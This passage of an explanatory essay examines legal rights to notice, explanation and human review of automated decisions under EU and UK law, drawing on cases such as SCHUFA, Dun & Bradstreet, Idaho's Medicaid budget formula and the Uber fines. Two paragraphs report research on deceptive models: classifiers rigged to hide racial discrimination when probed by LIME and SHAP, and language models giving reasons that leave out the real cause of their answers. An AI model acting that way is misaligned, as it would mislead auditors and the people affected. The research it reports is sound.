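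The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the national register. In January 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in the UK register, nearly a year after the government had made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for departments. Both registers have grown since. But while a register is incomplete, a claimant who finds no fraud model listed cannot tell whether the agency has none or has one but has not published it. In 2024, British campaigners learned through a freedom of information request that a model for checking benefit claims selected some groups more often than others.

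A full register entry can also leave out what matters most, as de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues found in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). They studied an unnamed Dutch city whose register lists 18 systems in use. One is Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Its entry describes the data, the articles of law behind the rules and the complaints procedure, and records that the city carried out two impact assessments. The researchers worked with eight people from the city administration, civil society groups and ombudsman offices to map how the system operates, and found hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone. These included wrongful refusals, a decline in performance and people's inability to contest a wrong decision.

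Avola's entry also states that caseworkers have discretion over the final decision. This describes the formal procedure but does not show how long a caseworker spends on each file, what other information they have, or how often they depart from Avola's result. An authority could publish these details alongside the description. Without them, an outsider should treat the caseworker's discretion as a claim that still needs checking.

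One difficulty is that registers have no clear audience. De Troya and colleagues cite Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, which could not establish whom the city's register was meant to inform, and other critics who think entries should be written mainly for regulators, ombudsmen and watchdogs. This seems right, because few claimants will browse a register, whereas an ombudsman with 30 similar complaints might. Registers may also help the authorities that complete them. Research by Nieuwenhuizen, cited in the same study, found that filling in entries pushes organisations to take stock of their systems and risks.

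Authorities often object that disclosure helps people cheat, as the Dutch government did when it defended SyRI. The objection is strong for exact thresholds. A tax office that announces it never checks deductions below €500 can expect many claims just under that amount. The objection is much weaker for a system's existence, purpose, data sources and error rates, since nobody can evade a fraud model by knowing that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people. Security concerns also limit disclosure about police and border systems. Only the Commission and certain national authorities will be able to read these systems' entries in the EU database, which allows some official supervision but doesn't help a traveller find out why border guards keep stopping her.

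### Notice to the person affected

The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about solely automated decisions and to describe their logic, significance and likely consequences. It must normally do so when it collects the data, or soon after it obtains the data from someone else. In practice, the information often appears in a privacy notice that the person clicked past long before the decision. An organisation can therefore give notice without the person realising that software made the decision to refuse her.

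The AI Act's duty of notice is wider because it also covers decision support. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to inform people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them, so an agency could not avoid the duty by having a caseworker sign the decision letter. The duty applies from December 2027, along with the other duties for high-risk systems. The Article does not require the notice to arrive with the decision, although that is when a person needs it. A useful notice would name the system, describe its part in the outcome and give an address for requesting reasons.

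### What an explanation must contain: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her as unable to afford it. When CK asked how it had reached that rating, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the rating.

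An Austrian court held in October 2019 that the company had not given CK enough information. The company sent her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK went back to court, and the judges there asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. It answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

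The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the explanation must help her give her side and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets the standard, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the gap between the good rating it had described to CK and the bad one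 behind the refusal.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted CK to receive more than this. The expert's list included the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth. The EU court did not adopt the list as a general requirement. CK can therefore insist on reasons she understands, but she has no automatic right to the material she would need to verify them.

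Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that no country may decide the outcome in advance.

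This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets, but it is slow for the person who needs the information. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the EU ruling. The right is also limited to solely automated decisions, although the EU court had already held in SCHUFA that a credit score counts as such a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that does not depend on how much a human took part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than systems for critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements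 of the decision. The rent claimant could therefore demand an explanation even if a caseworker had considered her file carefully.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. The right depends on Annex III systems being classified as high-risk, so it will probably have no practical effect before December 2027, even though the EU did not postpone Article 86 itself.

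### One refusal explained in three ways

How much an applicant learns depends on the form of the explanation. Suppose that a lender uses this formula and accepts anyone who scores at least 500:

score = 300 + 10 × income − 40 × missed payments + 8 × years at address

Income is in hundreds of euros a month, and missed payments are from the past two years. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has missed two payments and moved house a year ago. Her score is 300 + 240 − 80 + 8 = 468, so the lender refuses her.

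If the lender gives her the formula and the data it holds about her, she can redo the calculation. If she missed only one payment and the lender recorded it twice, she can show that her true score is 508 and that the lender should have accepted her. She could not have found the mistake from the formula alone. She also cannot learn from the formula why a missed payment lowers her score by 40 points, or whether years at an address have anything to do with repaying a loan. A real model may have hundreds of variables that interact, and the formula would then be useless to her.

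The lender could instead list the main factors that counted against her. American law has long required lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. She can see from such a short list where to look, but the order of the factors depends on whom the lender compares her with. For example, the average accepted applicant might earn €3,000, have missed no payments and have lived at the same address for six years. The average applicant overall might earn €2,500, have missed 1.5 payments and have lived at the same address for seven years.

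| Factor | Points lost against the average accepted applicant | Points lost against the average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments | 80 | 20 |
| Income | 60 | 10 |
| Years at address | 40 | 48 |

Both columns are correct, but one lists her missed payments as the main reason and the other lists her recent move. A lender that names only the main reason could therefore direct her attention away from the error without saying anything false.

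A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have changed the result: "Had your monthly income been €2,720, we would have accepted you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can provide it without revealing its model. It is easy to understand and gives her something to aim for. But the lender would also have accepted her with one missed payment instead of two, or after five years at her address. If she hears only about income, she may spend a year looking for better-paid work when correcting a record would have been enough. A lender should therefore give a counterfactual for each item that could have reversed the decision by itself. It should also date them, because if it raises the cut-off to 520 next month, an income of €2,720 will no longer be enough.

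Applicants in this example have little room to use such explanations to game the score, though lenders sometimes worry that they will. The lender can check income against payslips, and somebody who starts paying bills on time to improve her score is doing what the lender wants. Only the address is easy to misstate. If a variable is easy to fake and weakly connected to repayment, the lender has reason to stop using it rather than keep it secret.

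### Explanations that do not match the model

When a model just adds up three variables, anyone can check whether the explanation is true. Explaining a more complex model often requires a separate program, which can be wrong. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of a person's data and measure how the model's output changes. These copies often look unlike real people, and in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this. They built models that discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an artificial copy. The tools then frequently gave the harmless factor as the reason. The experiment shows that an auditor cannot rely on such tools alone when the company has a motive to deceive, though it does not show that any lender does this.

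Language models can produce misleading reasons without anyone intending it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified it with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. These were 2023 models, so the error rates do not carry over to current ones. An agency that has a language model write its refusal letters should still test the stated reason by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the result changes.

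Readers are not good at catching such failures. In a small experiment by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), people trusted a system about as much when its explanations had no real content as when they were genuine. An agency that judges its letters by how satisfied recipients are with them may therefore reward persuasive writing.

### K.W. v. Armstrong: a secret formula for disability budgets

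Idaho's case about care budgets for disabled adults shows how much can stay hidden until somebody obtains the evidence. These adults have developmental disabilities and qualify for institutional care, but they live at home or in the community with help from Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare sets a budget that limits how much help each person can buy. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The complaint, which Courthouse News quotes, alleged unexplained cuts of up to 42 per cent.

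Eppink (2023), a lawyer for some of those affected, later told a US Senate committee that when he asked how the state turned assessments into dollars, its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret". The state then offered to share the information if the residents promised to keep it confidential, according to the Associated Press (2016), but they refused and continued the lawsuit they had filed in January 2012. Within weeks the court ordered disclosure, which showed that the system was a set of formulas in what Eppink called a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet.

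It worked much like the credit score above. An assessor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94, and then adjusted it for her remaining answers.

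Disclosure of the formula and the records behind it allowed the plaintiffs to find out how the state had built it. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes their findings. The department had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds of others had identification numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and one showed a personal budget of $24 million. The software could use 733 records, about a fifth of the original total. One region was substantially underrepresented.

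The department replied that the sample was still statistically significant and that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that many budgets could be inadequate even if the average was satisfactory. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or hundreds of people. Yet the department had never checked how many budgets were too low, and it had not recalculated the tool every year as it knew it should. When people could still ask for a human to reconsider their budgets, 62 per cent of the reconsidered budgets went up, but the department had since abolished that step.

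The plaintiffs won under the due process clause of the US Constitution, which does not mention algorithms. Existing benefits count as property, so the state must use a fair procedure before it reduces them. Courts decide what is fair by weighing the importance of the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of an extra safeguard and the cost to the government. The federal district court in Idaho held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. In 2015, an appeals court had already found one of the department's notices inadequate because it did not give the reason people's budgets had fallen.

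The judge applied the same test to a booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities and behaviour. Assessors copied points by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet, but they could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. Its publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people might learn which answers brought more money. Judge Winmill found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these concerns. The state could limit disclosure to the relevant pages and add a protective order, which restricts what recipients may do with a document.

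He ordered the department to submit four plans within 90 days:

- to let people see the parts of the booklet they needed and use them on appeal
- to find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut
- to define the "health and safety" standard that decided many appeals
- to improve the tool and test it regularly

The order about representatives came about because many participants could not read the budget notice, and 859 of them had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. People in that position need help to use a spreadsheet.

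### The replacement that never arrived

In January 2017 the court approved a settlement to build a new tool, with 2019 as the goal. The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. It planned to give people their rating on every item and the key to the ratings, but not the manual that tells assessors how to conduct the interview. The plaintiffs wanted anyone whose budget fell to be able to get the manual on request. The scale's publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to allow this "under any circumstances", according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), although it sold the manual on its own website.

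The court again ruled against secrecy, holding that setting budgets with the scale while hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). The ruling stood after a challenge in March 2024. The publisher would no longer work with Idaho, and the department had to look for another tool.

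By then the department had also missed a court deadline of June 2022. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found the department in contempt, though Judge Winmill called it a close decision. He faulted the department for postponing the launch without asking the court for more time. He did not blame it for its earlier choice of scale, because a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the scale and nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the department as "back to square one" in January 2026, 14 years after the lawsuit began.

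While the search continues, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But the delay has affected care providers. In 2026 the legislature withdrew part of their pay rise, and News From The States reports that some lawmakers justified this by saying the money was meant to accompany the new tool.

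### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers who scored badly. SAS kept its source code and other details secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

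Correcting a score would also have been difficult because each teacher's result depended on the others'. To fix one mistake, the company would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which could have changed everybody else's score. An explanation of one teacher's result could never have covered this kind of error.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. He suggested that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secret intact. In the later settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the teachers could not verify them. This is a good rule where a deployer can manage without the system. Idaho still needed a way to set budgets, so the court there ordered the state to disclose its method and repair it.

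### The case for rights to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that a person can understand a decision perfectly and still be unable to challenge it, and both disputes support this. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the score, test alternatives or compare herself with similar people. Her explanation may be clear and legally sufficient, but the organisation chose what to put in it. Stewart argues that most reforms help only people who are given no reason at all. They neglect people who get a reason but no evidence, or who have evidence but no forum, no clear standard for winning or no remedy after they win.

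Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 per cent), while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. These figures are weak evidence of what access would do for other people, because lawyers prefer strong cases, and strong cases are more likely to produce evidence. A single researcher also classified the disputes and, in borderline ones, counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. This would tend to put the better cases in that group. Stewart acknowledges the selection effects and does not claim that access caused the successes.

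Even with full access to the evidence, the plaintiffs lost all six disputes about online platforms because American law shields platforms from liability.

Stewart's proposed remedy is a right to test the system with altered inputs before going to court. The refused borrower could enter one missed payment instead of two and see whether the answer changed. An American job applicant tested the tutoring company iTutorGroup in a similar way. After an immediate rejection, she applied again with a later date of birth and received an interview. Her complaint led the federal employment regulator to bring a case, which the company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

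Such tests would let a person check a counterfactual explanation without the company having to publish its model. But they would not protect every trade secret. The credit formula above has only four unknown numbers, so four well-chosen queries are enough to reconstruct it if the lender returns exact scores. Fraudsters could also probe a system until they found its threshold. A deployer can reduce both risks by limiting the number of tests, returning only the decision, or, as Stewart suggests for high-risk fields, having an approved representative run the tests. If the risk is still too great, a court or regulator can examine the system in private, as in the EU procedure for trade secrets.

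Changing the inputs also shows only how a system behaves. In Idaho, it would have shown how many dollars each answer was worth, but not that the state had built the formula from a fifth of its records or that nobody tested it afterwards. The plaintiffs needed documents and expert analysis to learn that. Institutions have reasons to withhold such information. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding scrutiny among six ways organisations responded across 43 disputes over AI.

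A deployer that wants to share such material may find that its supplier forbids it. Idaho was willing to hand over the manual for its replacement tool, but the publisher refused, and the state lost the tool as a result. Before signing a contract, an agency should therefore settle what an affected person, their representative and a court may see. If the supplier refuses, the agency can still choose another system, which is far cheaper than replacing one after years of work.

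## When a human counts as having made the decision

CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet under the GDPR only because software alone had rated her. If an employee had weighed her file and agreed with the rating, the company would have owed her much less. The Article 22 rights to human intervention and to contest a decision also depend on software having decided alone, so deployers and affected people have reason to argue about whether a human made the decision.

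### What a reviewer needs

Human involvement is meaningful if somebody considers the individual case before the decision takes effect and could realistically reach a different result. A signature alone does not meet this standard. An official who signs 400 refusal letters in four hours, or one every 36 seconds, is formally responsible for the refusals but has not considered the claims.

Human review after an automated decision is a remedy, as when a caseworker restores a rent benefit weeks after a system suspended it. The GDPR treats this later intervention as a safeguard for people subject to automated decisions, so a deployer cannot cite it as proof that the decision was not automated.

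General supervision covers the system as a whole. A manager who watches monthly error rates and can switch the model off may protect thousands of claimants, but does not review individual claims.

The table applies five conditions to the claimant whose employer reported a month's pay late.

| Condition | What the caseworker needs | A sign that it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The payroll records with their dates, the claimant's own account and the reasons for the flag | The screen shows only a score |
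| Competence | Knowledge of benefit law and of the model's usual errors | Nobody has told caseworkers about late payroll reports |
| Time | Long enough to read the file and phone the employer | A target of 60 files a day |
| Independence | A view of the case that does not start from the score | The form opens with "refuse" already selected |
| Authority | Power to pay the claim without asking permission | Caseworkers must justify every override to a manager, but never an agreement |

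*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the UK committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser in the British government, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. A caseworker needs all five: information, independence, permission, power and time. For example, a caseworker who has an hour but sees only a score still cannot find the late payroll report. Independence is the hardest to secure, because even a conscientious reviewer usually sees the score first. An agency could have caseworkers record a provisional decision before the score appears, at least for a random sample of files.

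### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" has long been a concern, as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes, because a deployer can argue that any human step takes a decision outside the rule. European data protection regulators rejected that argument in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a deployer cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies the output without influencing the result does not count as involved. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

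Guidelines do not bind courts, and these did not cover a company that produces a score and leaves the refusal to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a German case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information company. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the lending decisions.

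If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it had no duty to give OQ a full explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court hearing her case saw this gap and referred the matter to the CJEU.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Nobody disputed that software produced the scores, but as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, whether a score counts as a decision was contested. The judges reasoned that the GDPR's use of "decision" is broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A narrower reading would let companies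 get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

A scoring company in this position must therefore fit one of the three exceptions, provide the safeguards and explain the logic behind its scores. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody has objected.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose staff took part in decisions but nearly always followed the score. That reading fits the facts, although the judges did not examine what bank staff did or give a figure for "strongly". Their argument about circumvention also concerned three parties. A benefits agency that runs its own model holds both the file and the score, so the gap in OQ's case does not arise. A claimant would do better to argue that the agency's caseworker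 had only a token role in the decision.

### Uber and its drivers

Dutch courts considered how much human involvement is enough when drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber for dismissing them over alleged fraud. Uber replied that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It considered the staff's part little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. In a separate case in March 2021, the District Court held that Uber's rival Ola had made automated decisions when its software imposed deductions on drivers.

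A second dispute led to the largest fine so far for automated decisions. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and extended the complaint in 2021. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and in August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000.

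The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. If it flagged possible fraud, for example because a driver seemed to take needless detours or to accept trips without meaning to complete them, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

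The Dutch regulator found that Uber had breached the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had failed to inform drivers sufficiently about them, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This summary was published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

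Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that its policies included human review and let drivers dispute a suspension, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

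Whether software permanently removed drivers is a factual question for the courts. The rest of the defence does not refute the main finding, because even a brief suspension stops a driver's income before the driver can dispute it. The small number of drivers is relevant to the size of the fine, but the figure of 126 covers only one of the two grounds for deactivation and one of the five years.

European law caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion, and the regulator imposed 46 per cent of that. Two earlier Dutch fines arose from the same drivers' complaint: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The regulator says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and in October the EDPB reported that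 there was no final ruling. Even if the fine stands, the drivers would need to bring their own claim for compensation.

The regulator found no human involvement at all, so its decision gives little guidance to a company that employs reviewers. The Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling is more useful to such a company because it suggests the company must be able to show who its reviewers are and what they know.

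### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case
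- stop the system safely

The provider builds some of these measures into the product and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the rent claim, the provider could display the payroll dates beside the score and make overriding the score as easy as accepting it. The agency would have to train the caseworkers and give them enough time, because a well-designed screen will not help much if they are expected to review 60 files a day.

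The Act scales these measures to the risk and does not generally require a person to review every decision. An agency could therefore have trained supervisors and a working stop button while its software refuses individual claims automatically. The agency might comply with Article 14 but still have to justify those refusals under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification is essential. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches, two who judge independently will both accept about 4 per cent, but the figure remains 20 per cent if the second simply follows the first. EU or national law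 can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

Like the other duties for Annex III systems, these rules apply from 2 December 2027.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

EU law leaves regulators and courts to define a solely automated decision, but British law now defines it in Article 22A as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The rules on solely automated decisions therefore still apply when a caseworker adds nothing to a risk score.

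The UK also allows far more decisions to go ahead without a human.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Grounds for a solely automated decision using ordinary data | Contract, law or explicit consent | Any lawful ground for using personal data, except "recognised legitimate interests", a statutory list of purposes such as preventing crime |
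| Sensitive data, such as health records | Explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority |
| Who can refine the test of human involvement | Courts, with guidance from regulators | Courts, and ministers through regulations that Parliament approves |

For example, a British employer that wants software to reject job applicants no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. It can rely on its legitimate interest in recruiting efficiently, if the applicants' interests do not override it and the software does not use sensitive data. The employer must still provide the safeguards described earlier, such as notice and a way to contest the decision.

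Article 22D lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. They could exclude one-click approvals, or declare that a light check is enough. The law on public bodies may also change. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has a project on automated decisions by public bodies.

### What the official knew: the Tameside duty

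Under an older test in English public law, a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it, whether or not the decision is automated. Lord Diplock set out the test in a case about Tameside council. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council to carry out a school reorganisation that its newly elected majority opposed. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that he had no adequate basis for finding the council's conduct unreasonable.

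The law firm Browne Jacobson applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council that cannot explain where important inputs came from, or whether they are relevant and reliable, may struggle to defend its decision. For the rent claim, the official would need to know which records the model had joined and how often it wrongly flags honest claimants, but would not need to understand the mathematics.

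Under the duty of inquiry, officials generally decide for themselves how much to find out, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable official would have thought the inquiry sufficient. The duty may be stricter where liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent immigration detention case that suggests this for some detention decisions. Even the ordinary duty could help a claimant whom Article 22 does not protect, because an official may make a real decision while knowing too little about the AI tool that informed it.

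### Three hard cases

A regulator cannot tell from a 99 per cent agreement rate alone whether a caseworker is rubber-stamping the system's results, though the rate might raise suspicion. Each of the three caseworkers below reviews 10,000 files and overrides 100 results.

| Caseworker | Errors by the system | Errors corrected | Correct results wrongly changed | Agreement with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
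| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 99% |

Caseworker A reviews an accurate system perfectly. B misses nine errors in ten, and C makes the results worse. To tell them apart, the agency needs to estimate the errors itself, for example through blind checks on a random sample.

It should also count favourable and unfavourable results separately. If a lender's staff override 300 of 9,000 good scores and 2 of 1,000 bad ones, the override rate is about 3 per cent overall but only 0.2 per cent for bad scores. The finding in SCHUFA concerned low scores, which are also the results that most need a second look. High agreement should therefore prompt an inspection of how reviewers work. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* suggests checking whether they can see the underlying data, whether they have time to disagree, and whether an override causes them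 trouble.

When a human sees only the files that software selects, whether a human made the decision depends on what happens to the other files. If 2,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter sees only the 50 with the highest rankings, no human has considered the other 1,950. Privacy Track points out that a tool that hides low-ranked candidates can determine the outcome without issuing a rejection. The decision about those 1,950 people is solely automated, however carefully the recruiter reads the shortlist.

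A benefits agency that pays every unflagged claim is in a better position, because the people no caseworker sees get their money. Caseworkers do review the flagged claims, but they need to know that most of these claimants are honest, about six in seven in the earlier example. A caseworker who sees only flagged files can easily assume that most are dishonest.

In the last case, a social worker relies on an AI summary of an assessment. The summary contains no score or recommendation, and the social worker weighs the facts in it, but the software selected those facts.

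Such choices can be biased. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had language models summarise the real care records of 617 people, with each record presented once as a man's and once as a woman's. Google's Gemma tended to describe the men's needs in more serious terms, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable difference. Someone who read only one summary could not have noticed Gemma's bias, because each summary might seem reasonable on its own. Newer models may behave differently.

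UK asylum officials face a similar difficulty. The Home Office has tested one AI tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches policy documents. In its 2025 evaluation, the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 per cent were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the safeguards against inaccurate information entering decisions, and finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect decision quality.

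A manager may not know that an AI system wrote the summary. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in English public services, particularly support for children with special educational needs. Some described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into public chatbots. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a council cannot assess the effect of a tool it does not know its staff are using.

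A social worker who carried out the assessment and checks the summary against their own notes has made the decision. A budget manager who has never met the person and reads only the summary lacks the information to notice what is missing. Article 22 would probably not help the person in the second case, because a human did exercise judgement. They would have a better argument under the Tameside duty or the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. A council could reduce the risk by linking every statement in the summary to its source and requiring the manager to read the original before refusing or cutting support.

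### The dispute over "solely"

Critics argue that a rule confined to solely automated decisions rewards deployers for adding a nominal reviewer, and the difference in staffing costs supports them. If an agency refuses 60,000 claims a year, spending 20 seconds reviewing each takes about 333 hours, roughly a fifth of one employee's year. Spending half an hour on each takes 30,000 hours, or the work of about 18 employees. Unless somebody investigates what the reviewers do, the cheaper 20-second review may free the agency from Article 22 just as well as the half-hour review.

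The claimant may then be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, since she gets neither a real review nor the rights that come with a solely automated decision. In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, which Crick discusses, Green argues that such policies often expect people to do things they cannot do reliably. These policies can also give false reassurance about a flawed system. Experiments are needed to establish how well reviewers perform, but a legal test that assumes they succeed is risky.

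Defenders of the narrow rule reply that almost every decision now involves some software. If Article 22 covered all decision support, an official who consulted a spreadsheet might need a contract, a statute or explicit consent. They can also say that the law already disregards token reviewers, as the regulators' guidelines, the SCHUFA ruling and Article 22A show. This reply is sound in principle, but in practice the deployer is the first to judge whether its own reviewers are token, and the affected person seldom has the override rates or working times that would prove that judgement wrong.

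The UK's reform somewhat weakens the incentive to pretend that a human decided, because it lets employers automate openly. An employer could still use a nominal reviewer to avoid the duties to inform applicants and hear their objections. A better solution is to keep the prohibition limited to solely automated decisions, but base notice, reasons and a right to challenge on the decision's effect on the person, regardless of who or what made it. The AI Act partly does this, since its duties of notice and explanation also cover systems that support human decisions.

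Regulators will soon examine reviewers' work more closely. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that volunteer will look at candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and candidates' access to information about them. The regulators have not yet published a common method. If they ask only for descriptions of the hiring process, they will learn little about whether recruiters ever disagree with a tool's ranking.

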